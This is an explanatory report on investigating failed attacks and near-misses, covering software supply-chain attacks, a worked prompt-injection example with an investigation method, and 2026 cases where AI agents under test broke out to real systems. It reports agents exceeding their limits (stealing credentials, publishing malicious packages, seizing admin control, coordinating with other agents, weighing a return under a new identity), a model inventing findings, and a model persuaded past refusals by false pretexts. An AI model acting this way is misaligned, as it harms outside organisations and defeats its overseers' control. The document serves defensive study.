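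Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running unrelated speed tests when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered some odd errors from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced the problem to XZ Utils and published his findings on the oss-security mailing list on 29 March 2024. By then, the backdoored versions had reached testing and frequently updated editions of several Linux distributions, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

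Freund became suspicious because of a half-second delay, which the attacker could have removed by writing a faster backdoor. His ability to investigate was not luck, since open-source projects publish their code partly so that outsiders can examine it. That safeguard would have remained if the attacker had removed the delay, but there is no particular reason to think that anyone would then have examined the code.

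In the LiteLLM case in March 2026, the luck was that the attack froze a laptop, which almost anyone would notice. The half-second delay in 2024 was easy to dismiss, and it was lucky that the person who encountered it was measuring speed and had the skill to explain it. A project can reduce its dependence on such a person, for instance by having software automatically check each release for unexplained changes in speed or compare the published package with the public source code. Those checks would be designed safeguards, which could be tested.

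Freund's position also differs from that of the maintainer who refused an AI agent's code in July 2026. Reviewing contributions is a maintainer's job, so that refusal was a designed safeguard, but not one to rely on without support. Other accounts, probably fake, had pressed the XZ maintainer to share control of the project, and that pressure helped Jia Tan get the authority to publish releases.

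### Mistakes made by the attacker's AI

An AI model's faults sometimes hinder the attackers who use it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

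The agent often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results and lost some of the speed they had gained. Anthropic concluded that this unreliability was still an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Anthropic's account is evidence that invented findings hindered the attackers, but not that they saved any particular target. It doesn't explain why most of the attempted intrusions failed, and good defences at the targets may have contributed more than the invented findings did. Anthropic is also describing the misuse of its own product, using evidence that outsiders can't inspect. Critics in cybersecurity were sceptical, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated'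 cyber espionage campaign*.

A model's unreliability can protect a firm from attack, but only by accident, and the companies that build models are working to remove it because ordinary customers don't want invented results either. An attacker who failed because of a typing error has to take more care next time, but one who failed because of a model's limits only has to switch to the next model when it comes out.

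AI models may soon invent findings less often. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. If that pace held, this length grew about eightfold between the detection of GTG-1002 and October 2026. The measure doesn't count invented findings directly. But an agent that invents a password partway through a task will usually fail it, so models would struggle to complete tasks this long reliably if they still invented findings as often as before.

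The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that, in more recent tests by the institute, a pre-release version of that OpenAI model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters and hadn't asked for the attack. The figures therefore reflect both the models' ability to attack and their inclination to do so, and some of the increase may be in inclination. Even so, an organisation that judged itself safe in autumn 2025 should check again.

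The same thing can happen with the defender's own model. Suppose that the accounts agent obeys the hidden order, but the theft fails because the agent can't work out how to find the last fifty invoices. If the firm later upgrades to a more capable agent for reasons unrelated to security, it removes the only thing that stopped the theft. When an attack fails because of a model's limits, the record of the near-miss should therefore give the model and its version, and the firm should reopen the record before it changes either.

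### A refusal that works some of the time

Training a model to refuse harmful requests and instructions hidden in documents is a designed safeguard, but it can still fail. Anthropic says it trains Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, yet GTG-1002 got the model to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive work.

Whether a refusal would also stop a corrected attack has no yes-or-no answer, because a language model's output can vary from one run to the next. An order that the model refuses this morning may succeed this afternoon with the same wording, and rewording it gives the attacker a further chance. An allowlist, by contrast, gives the same result each time it checks the same address. The defender therefore needs to know how often the model refuses over many attempts and phrasings. One refusal in a log is consistent with a model that refuses 99 times in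 100 and with one that refuses every other time. It is reasonable to record that the refusal worked, but the entry means little without that rate, especially if the attacker can keep trying.

A firm that deploys somebody else's model can choose the model and version and write the instructions, but only the developer can retrain it. An update meant to improve something else could make refusals more or less common.

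It is also hard to establish that an agent refused. If the accounts agent read the hostile invoice and sent nothing, it may have recognised the order as an attack, or it may have overlooked or misunderstood the white text. The training worked only in the first case. In the others, the firm was relying on a weakness that the next version of the agent may not have. The agent's own explanation won't necessarily show which of these happened, because a model can invent its reasons, just as it can invent stolen passwords.

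The human-or-system scheme doesn't help much in classifying an AI model's refusal. A refusal stops an attack by not acting, so the scheme would put it in the system passive group with crashed servers and buggy malware. But it has more in common with an employee's refusal to skip the second sign-off, except that the firm can ask the employee why she refused.

Anthropic's second designed safeguard, its monitoring of how people use the model, did catch GTG-1002, because the campaign was long and persistent. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. The monitoring passes all four questions about whether a safeguard stops an attack, but it detected the campaign too late to protect the several targets the group had already broken into.

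### Safeguards that belong to somebody else

Anthropic's monitoring protected the organisations that GTG-1002 had yet to reach, though most of them probably knew nothing about the monitoring. PyPI's quarantine likewise protected LiteLLM's users in March. Both safeguards were deliberate. PyPI quarantines packages to stop malicious code from spreading, and it would presumably do so again. But a firm that uses LiteLLM can't adjust the quarantine, speed it up, or find out in advance when it will fail.

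The quarantine was therefore designed to provide protection, but the firm didn't control it. That makes it more than luck, but not one of the firm's own defences. It is like a fire brigade, which a sensible owner is glad to have while still finding out how long it takes to arrive and buying an extinguisher. In March the quarantine also depended on someone raising the alarm, and it couldn't remove copies that people had already installed.

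In March, LiteLLM reported that the attack did not affect customers running its official Docker image, a ready-made package containing the program and everything it needs. The image specified exact versions of its components, so it didn't pick up the malicious releases. Developers often fix versions this way just so that software behaves the same each time they build it, in which case the security benefit is a by-product. After the attack, Dholakia and Jaff made fixing versions a deliberate policy for LiteLLM's build system.

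LiteLLM's official image protected its users from the attack on PyPI in March, so a customer could easily have concluded that it was the safe way to get LiteLLM. But the March attack did not test whether the image would be safe if someone attacked the pipeline that made it. In October, the image was one source of the malware. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the images labelled "latest" and "main-stable", among others, contained the malicious version for more than two and a half hours.

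A waiting period looks sturdier because it doesn't depend on the attacker making a mistake. GMO Flatt Security runs a service that holds back new PyPI packages for three days, and the company says the October release harmed none of its users. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the mechanism is easy to follow, since an attacker can't shorten the delay by fixing a bug in the malware.

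The three-day wait works only if somebody discovers the malware in that time. Security firms scan new packages, so discovery need not depend on chance. In March, however, a researcher who had installed the package within minutes of its release discovered the malware after their laptop froze. A firm that waits is relying on other people to install the package sooner, and if nobody noticed a malicious release for three days, it would reach the firm on the fourth.

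## How to investigate an attack that failed

An investigation of a failed attack has to establish how far the attack got, what ended it, and what would have happened otherwise. It takes eight steps:

1. Notice the event.
2. Preserve the evidence.
3. Build a timeline.
4. List every barrier as held, failed, absent or never reached.
5. Name what ended the attack.
6. Replay the attack without the accidental protection.
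7. Repair each barrier that failed.
8. Verify the repairs.

No standards body has published the steps in this form. They combine the reviews that software companies write after outages with the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026. Those practices don't cover prompt injection, but they call for much the same evidence that someone investigating a prompt injection attack would need.

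An invented example shows how the steps work. A sales manager at a manufacturing company uses an AI assistant that reads her email, searches the company's files and answers routine messages. A stranger emails her to ask for a catalogue. The message contains hidden instructions for the assistant to find the company's confidential bid for a large contract and attach it to the reply. The assistant obeys, but the mail server rejects the reply because the attachment is 31 megabytes and the limit is 25. The company set that limit years ago to save storage space.

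### Noticing an attack that did no harm

The manager learns of the attack only because the assistant's daily summary lists a reply it could not send, with an attachment she never asked for. If she had deleted the summary unread, the company would probably never have known, because no file is missing and no customer has complained.

Near-misses often come to light through small oddities. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) describes one at the software company GitLab, where a database engineer noticed that a test server could not reconnect after a restart. The team found that a certificate had expired and that they had lost the key needed to replace it. The live service was still running only because its existing connections had stayed open. Any interruption would have made its servers reject new connections everywhere.

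Software teams seldom publish accounts of near-misses. The best evidence comes from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection that held 1,856 reports on software failures from 610 organisations by March 2022. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports that few of them described near-misses, though it gives no percentage. The VOID's researchers suggested that near-misses are harder to detect, don't trigger a company's formal incident process, and may hurt its reputation if published.

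This evidence has two limits. Companies may write up more near-misses internally than they publish. The VOID also counts an event as a near-miss only if the organisation had to intervene, which leaves out attacks that fail before anyone reacts. Still, Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who writes about software reliability, says in Surfing Complexity's *You’re missing your near misses* (2025) that he has yet to hear of a technology company that holds near-miss reviews. He adds that usually only a handful of people know about a near-miss, so the company depends on them to speak up.

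A company can notice near-misses more reliably by deciding in advance which events require a review. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common triggers for a postmortem, the written review that follows an outage. These include data loss, downtime visible to users, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person had to discover the problem. The email attack would qualify only as a monitoring failure. A company that uses agents could add its own trigger, such as any attempt by an agent, successful or not, to send something outside the company without a user's request.

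The October 2026 practices also recommend canaries, which are decoys placed where an agent has no reason to go. If the assistant opens a fake confidential file, the company gets an alert without relying on a manager to notice.

### Preserving the evidence

The company should save its evidence before deciding how much effort the event deserves, because some of it will soon disappear. For the email attack, the company needs at least five things.

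The company needs a record of the exact model version, because a different version might have ignored the hidden order. It also needs the system prompt, which contains the assistant's standing instructions, and the tool permissions, which show what the assistant could reach. In this case, it could reach every file the manager could open. The full transcript contains the hidden text as the model received it, followed by each search and tool call. Finally, the company needs a record of refused actions, whether the model declined them or another system blocked them. A log of sent mail would contain no trace of this attack, because the server never sent the reply.

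*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on input from 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It proposes recording, among other things, what the agent read from and wrote to its memory and which tasks it passed to other agents. Without these records, an investigator could miss an attack that began weeks earlier, when a hostile document left a false note in the agent's memory.

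Companies may delete their logs too soon to investigate attacks of this kind. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months could pass before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker has built up gradually. They also point out that the law doesn't specify how to record tool calls or changes to memory. Mitiga's co-founder also argues for longer retention in TechRadar, citing a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. The tip went undetected for 72 days, so a company that deletes its logs after two months would have had no record of it left to examine.

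According to the National Law Review, the October practices also call for investigators to preserve model weights (the numbers that training produces), intermediate versions of the model and the environments in which it ran. A developer can do this, but the manufacturer in the example rents its assistant and has no access to the weights. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop, which is covered in NIST IR 8621, wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence, because suppliers may control the technical records. A customer who asks for these terms after an attack has little bargaining power.

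Organisations can do some of the preparation without a supplier. Saul (2026), who runs the team that helps AWS customers respond to incidents, told the same workshop that organisations should list the accounts and keys their AI systems use, and map where their data goes, before an incident. With that list, the manufacturer could see within minutes which other files the assistant was able to reach.

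An investigator can ask the assistant why it attached the bid, but TechRadar's contributor advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not evidence, and keeping the logs where the agent can't alter them. NIST and its partners recommend having people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family, presumably because related models may share weaknesses.

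The evidence can itself cause harm, because the saved message still contains the hidden instruction and an AI tool that summarises the case file might follow it. The transcript also contains parts of the confidential bid, so the case file needs protecting too. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a tension between keeping prompts and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The manufacturer could restrict the full transcript to a few investigators and circulate a version with the bid removed.

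### Choosing which attacks to pursue

No team has time to do all this for every failed attack. Hochstein concedes that companies have far more near-misses than serious incidents and can't study them all equally. When a reader commented that he would always refuse to hold a review for every near-miss, Hochstein agreed. He suggests judging how much the company could learn from each one. That is sensible but hard to do at the end of a busy day, because a tired team will tend to decide that it has little to learn.

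Potential harm is easier to judge. The University of Utah tells its supervisors to rank near-misses by how serious they could have been. An event that could have injured or killed someone gets a full investigation. For a trailing electric cord, supervisors need only remove the hazard and tell people about it.

It also matters how far the attack got. Sbriz (2023), in *Using Near Miss Incidents as Risk Indicators*, observes that companies usually record a virus caught on an office computer as a success for the antivirus software, although the virus must have got past some other defence to get there. He would ask which layers of defence it evaded and what valuable resources were within its reach, but only for viruses whose methods expose a weakness.

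One workable rule is that a company should investigate an attack fully if it could have caused serious harm, got past at least one barrier that should have stopped it, and had no more than one designed safeguard left in its way. The company should also investigate an attack that didn't get as far if the method is new to it. For all other attacks, it can record the date, the method and the barrier that stopped the attack, then check the records each month for patterns. If the same filter keeps missing hidden text, the company should investigate even if each message was harmless.

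Nobody has tested this rule, and a small team may need a stricter one. But teams can apply it quickly because it requires only a rough idea of how far the attack got. The email attack clearly qualifies because it targeted a valuable document and got past several barriers before a file size limit stopped it. A similar message that the mail filter had quarantined would get one line in the records.

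### The timeline and the barriers

The timeline should start before the attack and end after its discovery. In the example, the stranger's message arrived at 08:52. The manager asked the assistant to deal with her mail at 09:10, and it tried to send the bid at 09:12. She read the summary at 16:30. The investigator also records that the company gave the assistant access to shared files in March and allowed it to send replies without waiting for her approval in June.

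These times come from different systems, whose clocks may disagree. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks and delays among the technical difficulties of reporting on agents. If the mail server's clock is three minutes slow, the server can appear to have rejected the reply before the assistant wrote it.

The investigator then lists everything that stood, or should have stood, between the message and the theft.

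| Barrier | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for hidden instructions in incoming mail | Failed | It delivered the message |
| The model's training to ignore such instructions | Failed | The transcript shows a search for the bid |
| A limit on which files the assistant can open | Absent | The assistant had all the manager's access |
| The manager's approval of outgoing mail | Failed | The rule covered new messages but not replies |
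| Attachment size limit | Held, as accidental protection | The server's rejection notice |
| Scan of outgoing mail for confidential files | Never reached | The server checks size first |

A barrier listed as "failed" needs a different repair from one listed as "absent". The company had never restricted the assistant's access to files, so it needs to build that barrier. It did have an approval rule, and people there probably believed that the rule covered all outgoing mail. Listing the rule as absent would hide that false belief, which may also have led the company to do without other safeguards.

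The outgoing scan did not cause the attack to fail. There is no evidence yet as to whether it would have caught the bid, though an investigator who saw the scan in the system diagram might assume that it would have.

A serious objection to any tidy account of this kind is that people write it already knowing the outcome. Nash quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who described a root cause as "simply the place where you stop looking any further". She argues that investigators construct causes rather than find them. In the email case, one investigator could stop at the filter that missed the hidden text, another at the model that followed it, and a third at the administrator who left replies out of the approval rule. All three accounts would be true, but each would lead to a different repair. Nash prefers the term "contributing factors", and according to InfoQ, only about a quarter of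 the reports in the VOID's 2021 study identified a root cause.

The table partly answers this objection because the investigator must examine every barrier, including those the attack never reached. But hindsight still affects which barriers the investigator lists. The day before the attack, nobody would have called the size limit a security barrier. To reduce this bias, a colleague who doesn't know how the attack ended can draw up the list from the system's settings. The investigator can also record what people knew when they made each decision. For example, when the administrator wrote the approval rule, before June, the assistant could draft replies but not send them, so the administrator had no reason to include replies.

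In The VOID's podcast episode *A Tale of A Near Miss*, Nick Travaglini of the software company Honeycomb made a similar point about a near-miss in 2023. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, was changing the names it used in monitoring data. One of Travaglini's colleagues realised that this could increase customers' bills, and Travaglini adds that it could have stopped some of their alerts from working. OpenTelemetry had announced the change only once, months earlier. Travaglini said that whoever wrote the announcement may never have heard of the Honeycomb tool that the change would disrupt, which is a reason not to blame OpenTelemetry.

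### Naming what ended the attack

The next step is to state what ended the attack and whether anyone had put it there for that purpose. Google's published postmortem template has a heading for this, "Where we got lucky", which follows "What went well" and "What went wrong".

Google's *Example Postmortem* fills in the template for an imaginary outage of a search engine for Shakespeare's works. Someone discovers a new sonnet, and crowds of people search for a word that appears in none of his known works. Each failed search uses up a little of the servers' resources because of an old bug. The servers crash, and the service is down for 66 minutes. Three entries appear under "Where we got lucky":

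- A mailing list of Shakespeare enthusiasts had a copy of the sonnet.
- The server logs happened to point to the resource that had run out.
- Adding the sonnet to the search index stopped the fatal searches.

Luck only shortened the imaginary outage, which still caused harm, but a footnote explains that the section on luck is "really for near misses". A separate heading for luck is even more useful when luck prevented all the harm, because otherwise good fortune would be listed with good work under "What went well".

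In the example, Google's engineers list nine follow-up actions, but none would ensure that the logs contain a useful clue next time. One action repairs the bug, which makes the clue unnecessary for this outage but not for the next one. A team should therefore decide, for each lucky entry, whether to replace the luck with something dependable or make it unnecessary.

Google's later *Postmortem Culture* chapter criticises a sample postmortem whose entry under this heading is "I can't believe we survived this one!!!" Google wants facts that a reader can check. For the email attack, the entry could read, "The mail server rejected the reply because the attachment was 31 MB and the limit is 25 MB. We set the limit to save storage. A smaller file would have passed."

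People will only supply such facts if they feel safe. Google asks for blameless reviews, which assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. The aim is to find out why that information was wrong or incomplete, and to stop people from hiding problems for fear of punishment. This is especially important after a near-miss, because there is no damage to reveal the problem. If the sales manager fears that colleagues will blame her for trusting the assistant, she can hide what happened by deleting one summary. Nash (2022) warns in *Tales from the VOID* that root-cause analysis can itself make people less willing to admit mistakes.

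Google backs up the principle with rewards. One engineer released a change that took down a critical service, and reversed it within four minutes. He received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause at a company meeting. Google is confident that its postmortem culture has reduced outages, but it offers no comparison with teams that work differently. A blameless review still leaves people responsible for the repairs, and it doesn't excuse the attacker.

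### Replaying the attack

The claim that only the size limit saved the bid is so far an inference. The company can test it by running the attack again in an isolated copy of the system, with the limit lifted and everything else as it was that morning. The copy needs a fake bid that resembles the real one and a receiving mailbox that the company controls. It must not have working passwords or a connection to the live mail server.

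The investigator should start by resubmitting the exact reply that the server rejected. The assistant had already obeyed the hidden order when it wrote that reply, so the only barrier left to test is the outgoing scan. If the reply arrives in the test mailbox, only the file's size kept the bid from leaving the company that morning, and the scan's entry in the table changes from "never reached" to "failed".

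Resubmitting the reply doesn't show how often the whole attack would work. To test that, the assistant has to read the stranger's message again, and a language model may respond differently each time. According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop report identifies this variation as an obstacle to reproducing AI incidents. A single replay therefore proves little. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each run, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 6 per cent of the time has a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten replays, and a 95 per cent chance in 50.

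The company runs the attack 50 times, clearing the assistant's memory before each run so that one attempt can't influence the next.

| Result with the size limit lifted | Runs |
|---|---|
| The assistant ignores the hidden order | 41 |
| The assistant obeys but can't find the bid | 4 |
| The outgoing scan stops the reply | 2 |
| The bid reaches the test mailbox | 3 |
| Total | 50 |

The three successes confirm that the attack can work from start to finish, although estimating the danger from them takes more care. The assistant obeyed in only nine of the 50 runs, so the company was unlucky that it obeyed on the real morning, and then lucky that the file was too big. The scan, which looks for the word "confidential" in outgoing messages, worked in two runs, but only because the assistant happened to use that word in its covering note.

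The resubmitted reply arrived on the first attempt. This doesn't contradict the 50 runs, because they started before the model had read the message, while the resubmission started after it had obeyed. An investigator who reported only the three successes could suggest that the bid was fairly safe that morning, even though every designed safeguard the attack reached had failed.

A replay is more reliable the more closely the test system matches the one that was attacked. If the supplier has withdrawn the original version of the model, the company can test its replacement, but the result will apply only to the replacement. Even with the right version, different settings for how randomly the model chooses its words can change how often it obeys the attacker's instructions. The investigator should record any such differences next to the result.

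Hochstein has a useful reply to people who distrust "what if" questions altogether. He thinks it matters more whether a near-miss reveals something that could become an incident than whether the near-miss itself would have become one under slightly different conditions. Even if the copy is imperfect, the replay shows that the approval rule ignores replies and that the scan depends on a single word, and both faults would remain if the stranger never wrote again.

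### Repairing the barriers and verifying the repairs

The company should first check whether the attack reached anyone else. The October practices call for investigators to check whether similar agents were involved or have the same failures in their controls. Other employees use the same assistant, so the company should search their mail for the hidden text and check whether any assistant has saved part of it to memory. It should also replace any password or key that the assistant opened while following the hidden instructions.

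Each failed or absent barrier then needs a repair. In its later chapter, Google recommends that every follow-up action have an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can verify. "Improve email approval" meets none of these requirements, while "The assistant can't send an attachment outside the company until a person approves it" at least describes a result that a colleague can test. Google also warns against plans to make people less error-prone, because changes to systems are usually more reliable. Telling the sales manager to watch for hidden text would be a poor repair, since she can't see it.

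The chapter includes a case in which such repairs seem to have helped. Google's automated maintenance system treated an empty list of machines as an instruction to act on all machines, and within minutes erased the disks of every machine of a certain type around the world. Users noticed little because Google had spare capacity elsewhere. Engineers spent several weeks adding checks to the system. When a similar failure happened three years later, it was much smaller and slower, which Google attributes to those repairs. This is one case, described by the company that made the repairs, but the explanation is plausible because the checks addressed the way the first failure had spread.

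In the email case, the company restricts the assistant to the files its task needs, extends the approval rule to replies, and makes the outgoing scan recognise confidential files by their contents. It also asks the supplier of the mail filter to deal with the hidden text. The size limit can stay, but the company shouldn't count it as a safeguard, because the attacker could ask for a smaller file.

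The company then replays the attack's original sequence of actions to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it, as NIST and its partners recommend. The Vanguard USA adds that operators should confirm that monitors, logs, lists of approved destinations and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent.

If the company replays the attack against the whole repaired system and the mail filter catches the message, the repairs to the approval rule and the scan remain untested. The company should therefore switch off the earlier barriers one at a time in the isolated copy, so that it can test each later one on its own. It should also try other wordings of the hidden order, because a filter may recognise only the original.

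The number of tests needed depends on the type of barrier. The approval rule should behave the same way every time, so a few tests of each kind of message will show whether it works. The model's refusals need many more tests. If a new version of the model reduced the attack's success rate from 6 per cent to 1 per cent, a set of 50 runs would still contain no successes about 60 per cent of the time. Fifty runs without a success are therefore weak evidence that the model now always refuses, which is a good reason to make the approval rule the main repair.

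Finally, an authorized person decides whether to switch the assistant back on and records the reasons. The October practices call for operators to document this decision and the risk they have accepted. Here, that person would record that the model may still obey a hidden order, and that the company is relying on restricted file access and human approval to prevent a theft if it does.

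## How AI laboratories and evaluators investigated their agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that AI agents they were testing had acted against real people or companies outside the tests. Although no outsider had told the agents to do this, the investigators had to answer the same questions as after a failed prompt injection.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the institute all call these events incidents, whether or not they did harm. If the term covered only harmful events, the most serious event at the institute would be a near-miss. The events at Anthropic and OpenAI would still be incidents, because their agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had received several warnings before the worst of the damage.

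### A refusal in somebody else's project

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers a test in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated computer network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

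The most serious attack was the one on the open-source project whose maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. The project, rather than the institute, provided this safeguard. The institute had not chosen the maintainer, could not have warned them of an attack it didn't know about, and had no one to replace them if they had been away that week. A member of the public also helped by suspecting the agent's code and opening it only in an isolated environment.

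The institute says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance" rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The agent might also have tried again after the refusal, because it considered returning under a new identity when someone publicly challenged its code.

The institute's own barriers did less to contain the agents. It points out that no agent broke out of the isolated test machines into its other systems, but none tried to, so an investigator should list that barrier as "never reached", not "held". Its security monitoring did work, flagging unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The monitoring was designed to protect the institute's network in general, and nothing monitored the test itself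 as it ran.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but that is not a failure rate for deployed products. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that the models' developers normally use to block hacking, in order to measure the most that the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules.

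The share isn't a reliable rate even for tests of this kind, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Much of the total therefore traces back to a single persistent agent.

The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider this soon enough as the models improved. The earlier models' limits had protected outsiders by accident. The institute now requires a reason for granting internet access in each test, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. It is also checking that each task has a legitimate solution, and auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

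### Searching old records for events nobody had noticed

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were behind an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two days later, although it had received no alert of its own, Anthropic started searching the records of its cybersecurity tests for signs that its Claude models had reached real systems. It found worrying transcripts the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests.

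The primary account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. The review covered 141,006 evaluations and found three incidents, which involved six runs. Four of those runs hit the same organisation.

In these tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. It had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, although the prompts stated that it had none. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

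The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. Without the search, these events would probably have stayed unknown, which is the main argument for searching old records. Investigators can search old transcripts again whenever they learn of a new kind of failure that existing alarms were not designed to recognise.

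In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its first review had missed, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had used AI agents to search the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, but it missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to have access. The incidents themselves had happened because of a mistaken belief about which tests were connected to the internet, so a search that relies on the same belief to select runs can leave out the ones that matter.

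Anthropic found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for the research organisation METR to examine. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

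Finding the known cases again is a reasonable but limited check, because Anthropic designed the search after seeing them. A harder test would hide invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. The search also depended on Anthropic having kept its records since January.

Anthropic also changed its explanation in the later assessment. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

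Anthropic reached this view partly by restarting the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw, and comparing what they did. When Anthropic made the signs of a real target clearer, Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might cause harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic had cited the internal research model's decision to stop its attack as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But the model continued the attack in most reruns, and Anthropic now says the original decision "may have been a lucky outcome". The reruns suggest that the model's restraint was a safeguard that usually failed and happened to work in the original incident.

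The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the case as a problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four separate model failures, since one partner built all four tests. That fairly explains how the models reached the internet, and Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But closing a connection doesn't change what a model will do the next time somebody leaves one open, so Anthropic had to fix both the isolation and the models' behavior.

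Anthropic has set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without the usual filters, and has added a test that a model can solve only by going outside the systems it is permitted to use. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

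Anthropic also tested its new monitors against the recorded incidents. The monitors that can block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. A second set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Both sets are meant to cover the same kind of event, so only a test against the real transcript could have shown this.

### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

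OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, during tests of their ability to hack. They obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. This was plainly an incident, but it is also useful for understanding near-misses because the agents had gone outside their limits several times before, and OpenAI had seen some of this behaviour.

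OpenAI describes the earlier signs in its technical report of 26 August. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI allowed in that setting. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 4 July, the agents' activity made an internal service unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, removed the agents' access, blocked the route they knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the internet again by another route.

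The early July event was an incident for OpenAI, whose service the agents had taken over, and a near-miss for the companies they might have reached from there. The responders treated it mainly as a fault in one service and repaired that fault quickly, but the agents still tended to look for another way out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders responsible for this response did not realize how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen such messages in May.

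Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that "with the benefit of hindsight", some could have prompted an earlier response. Hindsight also makes the decision of 27 June look worse than it may have seemed at the time. An alert about suspicious network activity during a hacking test has an obvious innocent explanation, and the people on call may have seen many like it. But the same explanation will be available for every real escape from a hacking test, which is a reason not to dismiss an alert on that basis alone.

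OpenAI treated some other failures as warnings. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes unwanted behaviour by a model that staff were using internally for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. An investigator would recommend much the same after a near-miss. The post's summary does not link those failures to the attack on Hugging Face, and it would be wrong to assume a link. The technical report shows that OpenAI had monitored models' reasoning mainly in internal coding work, and less in research tests like the ones behind the attack.

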